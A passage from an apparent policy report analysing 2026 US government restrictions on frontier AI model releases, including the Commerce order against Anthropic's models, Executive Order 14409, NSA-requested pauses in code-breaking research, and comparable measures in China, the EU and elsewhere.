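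BIS's past positions make that hard. According to Harvard Law Review, the agency explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either, because it reveals nothing. The agency's 2009 and 2014 opinions on remote computing support the same conclusion, as does a 2011 opinion. Companies have relied on all three opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June. McGuire adds that the Biden administration generally exempted foreigners inside the United States from its controls on emerging technologies because it worried about the effect on business.

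The government's best reply is that if a customer can copy part of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, a process called distillation, then Anthropic gradually hands over its technology. Anthropic supported this argument when it warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories had extracted its models' abilities this way. However, legal commentators reconstructed the argument, since Commerce never had to defend the order in court.

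Harvard Law Review answers it with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to something like the source. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation should not turn a chatbot's answers into a release.

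The risk of distillation is also a poor justification for the cutoff. It applies to every hosted model, but Commerce restricted only two. Because distillation takes a very large number of answers, the risk supports limits on heavy users or on customers linked to rival laboratories. It does little to justify cutting off a person who asks ten questions a day.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used an exemption for software that its owner has widely disseminated. That argument would also have had a weak point, because if customers never receive the model, it is hard to see how giving them access disseminated it.

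Lawyers disagreed about whether the order would have held up in court. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was "at least" plausible on its face, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock and others also raised a First Amendment objection, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. An order limited to the weights, or to customers in China and Russia, would have been much more likely to survive in court than Lutnick's.

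### Why other powers fitted worse

Commerce could have put the models on its control list, which assigns each controlled item a classification number. The only entry for model weights belonged to the shelved AI Diffusion Rule and did not cover hosted access. Mayer Brown points to a temporary category, numbered 0Y521, for items that BIS wants to control before it chooses a permanent entry. Using it would have required BIS to publish technical parameters, so that other developers could tell whether their own models were covered.

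Sanctions law would have been hard to use because it exempts informational materials. Harvard Law Review also discusses Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' exploitation of American communications technology. Its drafters had imports in mind, and it requires officials to decide which countries or people are adversaries, a finding they were unlikely to make about Canada.

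An is-informed letter let Lutnick act without defining a category of models or naming an adversary. That is a good reason to expect BIS to use such a letter again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The only known court challenge to the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo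 Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials.

Anthropic did not join the suit. It was negotiating with the same officials, and publicly thanked the administration for its "ongoing partnership".

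Lutnick lifted the order seven days after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reported on 31 July. In it, a lawyer at the firm, which represented Legion, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the Commerce Department's legal theory remains untested in court. Short orders are hard to challenge because the government can end them before a court reaches the merits, and because the developer with the strongest claim has the most to lose by suing.

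### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Many people suspected another motive for the cutoff, a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department earlier in 2026. The department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had wanted to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to a US business. The label keeps Claude out of military work, including contractors' work on Pentagon contracts, but does not restrict ordinary customers.

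Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. A federal judge in California found the designation an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, as the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) recounts. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority, which found ample support for the department's view that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk. Judge Henderson dissented.

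On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing. Morse's reason was that the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. Although the case does not involve export law, it bears on how far judges will defer when the government calls an AI company a security risk, and so on Commerce's chances if somebody challenges the next letter.

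Some evidence suggests that the government held a grudge against Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable capabilities. McGuire saw "deep personal animosity" between the government and Anthropic, and wondered whether the same thing would ever happen to OpenAI or Google.

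Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026). He is a long-standing critic of Anthropic, so his denial is weak evidence, but the sequence of events supports it. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the Treasury and Commerce departments led the response. The settlement terms are stronger evidence. If the government had used the order to win the Pentagon's argument, it would have asked for concessions on weapons or surveillance, and none of Anthropic's published commitments mentions either. Commerce lifted its order after 18 days, while the Pentagon's label stayed in place. In September Lutnick said of the company, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

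Lutnick's remark suggests that officials cared most about whether Anthropic would do as they asked. Concern about Mythos's abilities was real and came before Fable 5, but the bad relationship between Anthropic and the government probably explains why officials moved from a phone call to a legal order in an afternoon. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 Sol and it agreed, which fits this reading.

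## Who now decides when a US model is released, and to whom?

Legally, the developer decides, because no federal statute requires a company to get permission before releasing an AI model. Executive Order 14409, the main federal policy on model releases, sets up a voluntary scheme. But since June 2026 the White House and the National Security Agency (NSA) have gained a large say over the release of the strongest models from a few American companies. They work mostly through private requests, and the public has sometimes learned of a request only weeks after the companies complied.

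### The companies' own lists

Companies chose who could use their most dangerous models before the government did. In April 2026 Anthropic unveiled the first version of Mythos but gave it only to about 40 organisations because it was so good at attacking computer systems. Anthropic named only 12 of them, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). One source told Axios that the NSA was among the unnamed organisations, even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI ran a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model.

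Anthropic wanted Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, so that a bank, for example, could use Mythos to find and repair flaws in its own systems before criminals had anything as good. In the spring, Anthropic chose the defenders itself, although it had a commercial interest in the choice and no duty to explain it. The government also had reason to care who was chosen, since many of the partners were overseas. By early June officials were approving names on the list, and the quarrel over it contributed to the 12 June cutoff.

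### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June, ten days before that cutoff. Section 3 covers releases and gave officials 60 days to build the scheme.

**The classified benchmark.** Agencies must develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

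Keeping the benchmark secret avoids showing attackers which skills the government worries about. But officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may have to ask whether its model is above the threshold. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues for openness on the ground that published findings help later researchers.

**Up to 30 days of government access.** A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets. A May draft of the order set the period at 90 days.

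The 30 days end when the partners get the model. If a company hands over a model on 1 March and uses the full period, its partners get it on 31 March. The order sets no date for public release, which could follow the next day or months later.

Developers may "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners". This clause turned a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had been making themselves into a joint one, but it does not settle who decides when a developer and the government disagree about a partner.

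Section 3 of the order says that nothing in it authorises the government to create a compulsory licence or clearance for releasing models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes this as an explicit prohibition, but the wording only denies that section 3 grants such a power. Section 5 leaves intact the powers departments already have under other laws, including export control, so Commerce did not breach the order when it required a licence for Anthropic's models ten days later. Section 5 also says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that felt coerced into the voluntary scheme could not sue on the ground that the order calls it voluntary.

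The order has no procedure for rejecting a model after a bad result, no deadline for the government's answer and no appeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer might decline to take part, the threshold might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

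The order is also meant to widen access. It directs officials to help state and local authorities and small operators, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also created a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. The White House launched the clearinghouse in mid-July, about two weeks late. In the 2027 budget, the Treasury, which leads it, had not specifically asked Congress for money to run it.

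The NSA has a conflict of interest here. On 5 June a presidential memorandum told the security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, and in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One, citing the New York Times, also reports that the NSA has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Because the NSA exploits software flaws, it can lose when a model that helps everyone find and fix them is released. No public evidence shows that this conflict has influenced a decision, but the benchmark is secret, so outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

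### Approved users, June and July

Before the framework was in place, OpenAI agreed to officials' request to launch GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview for customers the administration had approved. The preview began on 26 June, the same day Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5's developer was under a legal order, while OpenAI had only received a request, but in both cases the government decided who could use the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July, so the restriction on it lasted weeks at most.

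The change of approach unsettled an industry that had expected this administration to leave it alone. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry missed the Biden administration's style of regulation. Trump had rescinded Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, but his new order gives agencies some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

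On 17 July CNBC reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, that officials were choosing who got the newest models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, concluded that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now needed government approval, and linked the change to a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House responded that participation was voluntary and denied that it approved releases.

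Both accounts could be accurate. CNBC's sources described control over the list of early users, while the White House denied control over the release itself. The executive order provides for a government role in choosing early users and disclaims a compulsory role in the release. The distinction means little to a company that isn't on the list, because it can't use the model until general release. Control probably shifted over a couple of months. CNBC presented the change as new in July, but officials had already approved 111 organisations for Mythos before the June cutoff.

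### The framework that only some companies have read

On 3 August, two days after the deadline, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials met companies the next day to discuss it. They told major developers that it would not cover open-weight models.

The White House has not published its AI review framework. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc", while large technology companies offered ideas that would protect their federal contracts. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the text made public and that open-source developers had largely missed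 the preview. Companies that have read the rules can schedule their tests and launches around them, whereas a start-up with a strong new model may not learn of the rules until an official calls.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explained on 2 September that the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to enforce a request for records in an attempt to get the document. Within two weeks the government had handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they disclosed very little. In October Conner was still asking which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to the UK, whose AI Security Institute tests American models and lost access to two of them in June.

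It is also unclear how much testing takes place. In August, Kosiba would not say whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

### The pause in code-breaking research

The government next began to influence research inside the companies. Over the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken modern encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The administration asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it.

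Reuters' two sources said that all three companies did so, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic had been holding back since October, and Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. The press first reported a pause, by OpenAI, on 30 November, at least a month after Anthropic began holding back. On 3 December, the New York Times named the NSA as the source of the request.

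The NSA has since shown the companies proposals that go further. According to Reuters' sources, it is considering these steps:

- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work.
- The agency would get the first look at any significant code-breaking result.
- Developers would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken a step like the last one. They said on 5 December that they were restricting what customers could do against widely used cryptography. This is a new kind of limit because it removes one ability and leaves the models available, whereas the June order withdrew whole models from everybody.

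Under the clearance proposal, US AI companies, which employ many foreign specialists, would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers could have their own results classified and lose the right to read them.

Critics doubt that any of this would protect the country. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reported similar objections from large companies and independent experts. The timing supports them, since the pause has delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If that gap holds for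 cryptography too, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of Anthropic's lead. OpenAI and Anthropic also found cryptographic weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third laboratory could find them too.

The best argument for the pause is that it gives banks, browsers and government networks time to move to stronger encryption. That move takes years, and a stolen result could do damage long before it is finished. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what. But he also called encryption "a little bit of special case", so OpenAI may still object, as it did in June, to government-approved customer lists.

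On 8 December the NSA said in a statement that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", and was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies (Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The NSA almost certainly did ask them. Three news organisations reported the request from unnamed sources, Altman's public remarks fit it, and the NSA did not deny it when it had an easy chance to.

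A second claim by VandeHei has much less support. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA's checks on unreleased models were "like a secret regulatory regime". He named no models, dates or legal powers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 account for two, so "several" implies at least one case that is not publicly known, but no other outlet has confirmed one.

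### Is it licensing in all but name?

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company must ask permission before it acts, the government may refuse, and a company that goes ahead anyway faces a penalty. The US arrangement has some of these features for some companies.

| Decision | Who decides on paper | What has happened since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model needs review | The NSA director, by a secret threshold | No public list of covered models |
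| Who gets early access | Developer and government together | Officials choose, according to CNBC's sources |
| When the public gets it | The developer | GPT-5.6 waited until July; Axios reports other delays |
| What research a developer does | The developer | Three companies paused code-breaking work at the NSA's request |
| What customers may do | The developer | Two companies limit work on cryptography, and the NSA has proposed rules |

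On penalties, Conner's description of the system as "de facto" licensing is more convincing than the White House's description of it as "voluntary". Anthropic refused officials on 12 June and received a binding order by that evening. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has since implied that other companies could expect the same if they ignore the voluntary process. The government is also a large customer, so a developer that refuses may risk losing contracts as well as receiving an export order.

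However, the companies might have done much of this anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their best hacking models in the spring without a government request, so a staged release today does not prove that officials forced it. GPT-5.6 is better evidence of government influence, since OpenAI publicly objected to making such limits the norm and still complied. The pauses in cryptography research are stronger evidence still, because companies rarely stop promising work for weeks when their rivals are close behind.

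In some ways the arrangement is harder on developers than a licence would be. A licensing law would normally set out the test for approval and a deadline for the decision, and a company that was refused could ask for reasons. Developers now have none of these guarantees in public law. In exchange they get speed and privacy, and perhaps more room to bargain.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the treatment of leading closed models with strong hacking ability, and of code-breaking research at the three companies. It doesn't describe the treatment of open-weight models or the many commercial models below the threshold. Judged by what happens to a developer that refuses, most of this activity still belongs at level 3 of the six-level scale, though the government could still issue a binding order, which would be level 4. If the NSA's clearance requirement became a general rule, code-breaking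 research would move to level 5.

Forecasters should word their questions carefully. "Will the United States require a licence before the release of a frontier model?" could resolve as "no" for years while companies hold models back because officials asked them to. A question about whether a credible news organisation will report that a developer delayed or narrowed a release at the government's request would capture more of these cases, but would still miss requests that stay secret.

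### Bills that would write it into law

Several bills, including the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government a statutory role, though they differ in how much power they would give it. A Senate draft from September would go furthest by letting the government block models it judged unsafe. The Congressional Research Service describes two other proposals. H.R. 6356, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, would require evaluation of certain models before companies deploy them. The discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 covers transparency, assessment and security testing of frontier models.

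Like the Remote Access Security Act, these bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, and their committee chairs can hold hearings and subpoena the August framework without the president's approval, so at least part of it will probably become public in 2027.

A statute is harder to get because it needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Trump condemned "overly burdensome regulation" in his order, and his officials already get much of what they want by asking. A licensing law would give them firmer legal ground than Lutnick had in June, but it would oblige them to publish a test and defend their decisions. The administration therefore has little reason to support one unless a company refuses a request and wins in court.

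Congress is more likely to pass narrower measures, such as a duty to publish the framework or to test the most capable models before release. Supporters could attach them to the annual defence bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Congress usually finishes that bill in December, so even a modest law on model releases is unlikely before the end of 2027. A serious cyberattack that investigators traced to an AI model could lead Congress to act sooner, and would probably revive the stricter proposals.

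## What are China, Europe and other governments doing?

China is the only country besides the United States with an extensive system of controls on AI models. It has licensed domestic public AI services since 2023, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on its leading technology. The European Union can take a model off its market but cannot obtain one that the US government withholds. Most other governments have no frontier developer to regulate and are trying to depend less on foreign ones.

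### China's rules at home

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Under the Measures, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. Companies that use a model only internally do not have to register. The requirement is level 5 on the six-level scale, a general rule that licenses access. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

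The assessment mostly tests the content of answers. A technical standard from February 2024 requires companies to write at least 2,000 test questions and put at least 1,000 of them to the model. 90% of the answers must be acceptable, and the model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of forbidden questions. Many of the risks listed are political, such as calls to overthrow the state. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the authorities were building another benchmark, for problems such as data leaks and false answers.

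The 2023 measures also let the regulator have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules, and China's internet filters block ChatGPT. American developers also restrict access from their side. OpenAI cut off API access from China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services in September 2025.

China is already at level 6 for foreign hosted models, because the state shuts ordinary citizens out of them as a standing policy. The policy depends on where a model comes from and has little to do with how capable it is. People can get around it by using software that disguises their location or by downloading a foreign open-weight model. China censored the internet long before it had chatbots, so its early arrival at levels 5 and 6 is a poor guide to what a democracy will do.

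### What China has adopted, and what it has only discussed

China recently tightened its rules on taking AI abroad after Meta tried to buy Manus, a start-up known for its AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The government also issued rules in early June, in force from 1 July, that tightened its control over overseas investment deals.

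Around the same time, officials discussed much stricter measures. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) cited three people who said the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. One source said officials also discussed making it an offence under the national security law to leak AI technology. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the ministry discussed limiting foreign downloads of model weights while still letting foreigners use hosted services.

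Legal scholars had suggested a tiered system in May. Developers of basic open-source tools would make a simple filing, developers of more advanced ones would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside China or off the public market. None of this was law, and Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* noted in late July that China had published no regulation.

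The draft China published on 16 October was milder. 商务部 (2026), an announcement by the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology, proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment.

荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an analysis for a Chinese magazine, lists the tests. The core technology of a large model needs a licence if the model meets any one of these conditions:

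- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The Biden administration's control on model weights also used the figure of 10^26. Unlike a fixed number, the top-ten test will not go out of date. The draft would ban some exports outright, including models trained on data that China classes as "core" to the state and technology for generating malicious code with AI. Exporting technology for finding software flaws with AI would require a licence.

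The effect of China's export rules on a foreign customer depends on how the customer gets access to the model. Suppose a bank in Brazil wants to use a Chinese model with 2.5 trillion parameters. According to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the bank could use the model through an app or API without a licence. The developer would need a licence to install the model on the bank's own servers. It would also need one to run the model in its own cloud abroad or to publish the weights, but would get it almost automatically. The rules would not cover technology that was already public.

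China's draft therefore does not restrict the kind of access that the United States cut off in June. It mainly targets ownership and possession, so it belongs mostly at level 2, with controls on weights. Chinese companies can keep selling AI services abroad, but a company like Manus would find it much harder to leave China.

One part is already binding. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use or come under foreign control, even if the deal was already under way. Six days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had gone through the process. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) called this state approval, while ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) described a completed registration.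 Registration is more accurate, because the announcement requires information about the parties, the technology and its price but includes no procedure for refusal.

China will probably adopt the draft. It has adopted earlier draft changes to the same catalogue, once after about a year (December 2022 to December 2023) and once after about six months. In the more recent case, the ministry asked for comments on 2 January 2025 (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*) and adopted the changes that July (CSET, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). At the same pace, the final AI rules would come between April and October 2027. However, two cases are weak evidence, and the ministry could still change the thresholds.

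Some Chinese developers have begun to limit their own releases. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reported on 8 December that MiniMax and DeepSeek were delaying publication of model weights. MiniMax said that its new M4 model had broken published cryptographic schemes and found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company removed some abilities from the public version and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China.

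This resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing and the scholars' idea of keeping the most sensitive models at home. No public evidence shows that officials asked for it. Ma's article in Global Times, a state newspaper, presents it as the companies' own responsible choice.

### Europe can refuse a model but cannot demand one

European customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, along with all other customers. On 8 July, after the Commerce Department had lifted its order, Mythos was still open only to some trusted US organisations, according to The Straits Times. A European cyber agency that wanted to use Mythos to find flaws in its own networks needed approval from Anthropic and, in practice, from US officials, who by then had a say in which organisations became partners.

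Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, which puts Britain at level 3. Developers get expert testing in return for giving access. But no British statute entitles the government to see a frontier model, and the institute had no legal protection when Anthropic switched the two models off in June.

The EU has much stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones have extra duties, such as testing for serious risks, and the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can act in steps:

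1. It can demand documents and, if they do not settle the matter, evaluate the model itself, including through an API or the source code.
2. It can open a dialogue with the developer and make any promises that result binding.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. If the developer does not comply, it can impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

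An Article 93 measure would be a level 4 control, which is a binding order on a named model. The Commission does not appear to have used this power yet.

These powers do little to reduce Europe's dependence on Washington. They apply to models that a developer offers in Europe, and they let the Commission inspect a model for risks but not use it to defend European networks. If the Commission threatened to remove Claude from the market to get Mythos for its cyber agencies, the threat would fall mostly on European businesses.

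National regulators can act sooner under privacy law. Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks until it had made changes. Like Anthropic, OpenAI negotiated the return of its service within a month. The Italian order cut the public off from a leading AI service three years before the Commerce Department did, though for a different reason. The authority issued a similar order against DeepSeek in January 2025.

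### India, Japan and the Gulf states

These governments have less frontier AI to restrict, and their attempts to restrict it have been mild. On 1 March 2024 India's IT ministry advised large platforms to get government permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indians. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. Japan's AI law of May 2025 lets the government investigate and advise developers but has no penalties.

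The June cutoff worried people in these countries because it showed that Washington could end their access in an afternoon. In July, Reddy argued in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, published in an Indian policy newsletter, that the American scheme would gradually move towards compulsion, partly because trusted partners gain a commercial advantage. For India, Reddy concluded that nobody could be sure who would get the best models.

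A country in that position can build its own models, and several had started before June 2026. India approved its AI mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion and chose the start-up Sarvam a year later to build a national model. In December 2025 the Japanese press reported a plan to spend about ¥1 trillion, or roughly $6 billion, over five years on a domestic model. Saudi Arabia set up a state-owned AI company, Humain, in May 2025, the same month that the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt data centre campus with American partners.

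The June order cannot have caused any of these programmes. Any increase in spending that it causes should appear in the next budgets, which Japan's cabinet normally drafts in late December and India's finance minister presents in February. The Gulf states have money but need US licences for the chips, so by spending more they would replace dependence on American models with dependence on American hardware.

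Using Chinese open-weight models is cheaper. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) found that these models were already widely used around the world and might change which countries others rely on. They are some months behind the best American models, but no government can switch off a model that an Indian company runs on its own servers. Beijing could still block the next version's release, so the reported July talks matter to importers even though the October draft favours open releases.

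| Government | Measure | Date | Legal status | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Registration of public AI services | August 2023 | Adopted rule | 5 |
| China | Blocking of foreign hosted models | In the August 2023 rules | Adopted rule | 6, for foreign models only |
| China | Export controls on leading models | October 2026 | Draft, but registration is compulsory | 2 |
| China | Keeping the most sensitive models at home | Mid-2026 | Scholars' proposal and reported talks | 5 or 6 if adopted |
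| EU | Power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | August 2026 | Statute, apparently unused | 4 |
| Italy | Orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek | March 2023, January 2025 | Binding privacy orders | 4 |
| UK | Testing before release | Since 2023 | Voluntary agreements | 3 |
| India | Permission for under-tested models | March 2024 | Advice, dropped after two weeks | 3 |
| Japan | Investigation of and advice to developers | May 2025 | Statute without penalties | 3 at most |
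| Gulf states | No notable control on models | – | – | – |

### Does one state's restriction lead to another's?

China sometimes clearly responds to American controls with its own. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. Ten days later China announced new controls on rare earth minerals and batteries, according to Cui's *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) notes that a ministry spokesman presented them partly as an answer to the American rule. China also copied an American method. According to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, it claimed power for the first time over trade between two foreign countries,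 as the United States had long done with chips.

The AI cases look different.

| First move | Possible response | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on chip-making and memory, 2 Dec 2024 | China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the US, 3 Dec 2024 | 1 |
| US half-ownership rule, 29 Sep 2025 | China's controls on rare earths and batteries, 9 Oct 2025 | 10 |
| US order on Anthropic's models, 12 Jun 2026 | China's draft on AI technology, 16 Oct 2026 | 126 |
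| China's draft on AI technology, 16 Oct 2026 | US rule on remote computing, 19 Nov 2026 | 34 |

China responded to controls on goods after one day in one case and ten days in another, but took 126 days to respond to the Anthropic order. It had already taken steps in this direction with the Manus decision in April and the investment rules of early June. The reported meetings took place in the month before 8 July, so they may have begun before or after 12 June. The Chinese and US governments were probably both reacting to Mythos, which appeared in April. The Straits Times' sources said that Chinese officials feared Washington would use it against China, while US officials worried that China would get hold of it.

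The trade expert Wendy Cutler warned that Washington might answer the October draft with restrictions of its own, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The US issued a new rule 34 days later, but it does not look much like retaliation. It closed a gap in the chip controls that the House had voted to close in 2024, and it removed the American control on model weights just as China was proposing one.

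American controls may also influence other governments more slowly, by giving them a precedent. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesman defended the draft by saying that all major economies restrict such technologies and that China had looked to international practice. The 10^26 threshold suggests that the ministry's officials had read the American rules closely.

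Outside China, the timing of government actions gives almost no evidence that the June 2026 order prompted them. Italy and India issued their orders and advice before then, and EU legislators had already decided in 2024 when the Commission's powers would start. Forecasters should therefore expect a Chinese countermeasure within weeks of a major US control on goods, but raise the odds of access restrictions elsewhere only slightly after an order like the one in June.

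Countermeasures can also disappear quickly. China suspended its October 2025 controls after trade talks in Malaysia, though Pillsbury points out that it kept the legal framework, so it could bring them back at short notice. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the two governments opened a dialogue and an incident channel on advanced AI in September 2026, but Beijing still published its draft the following month.

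## What happened when governments tried to control cryptography?

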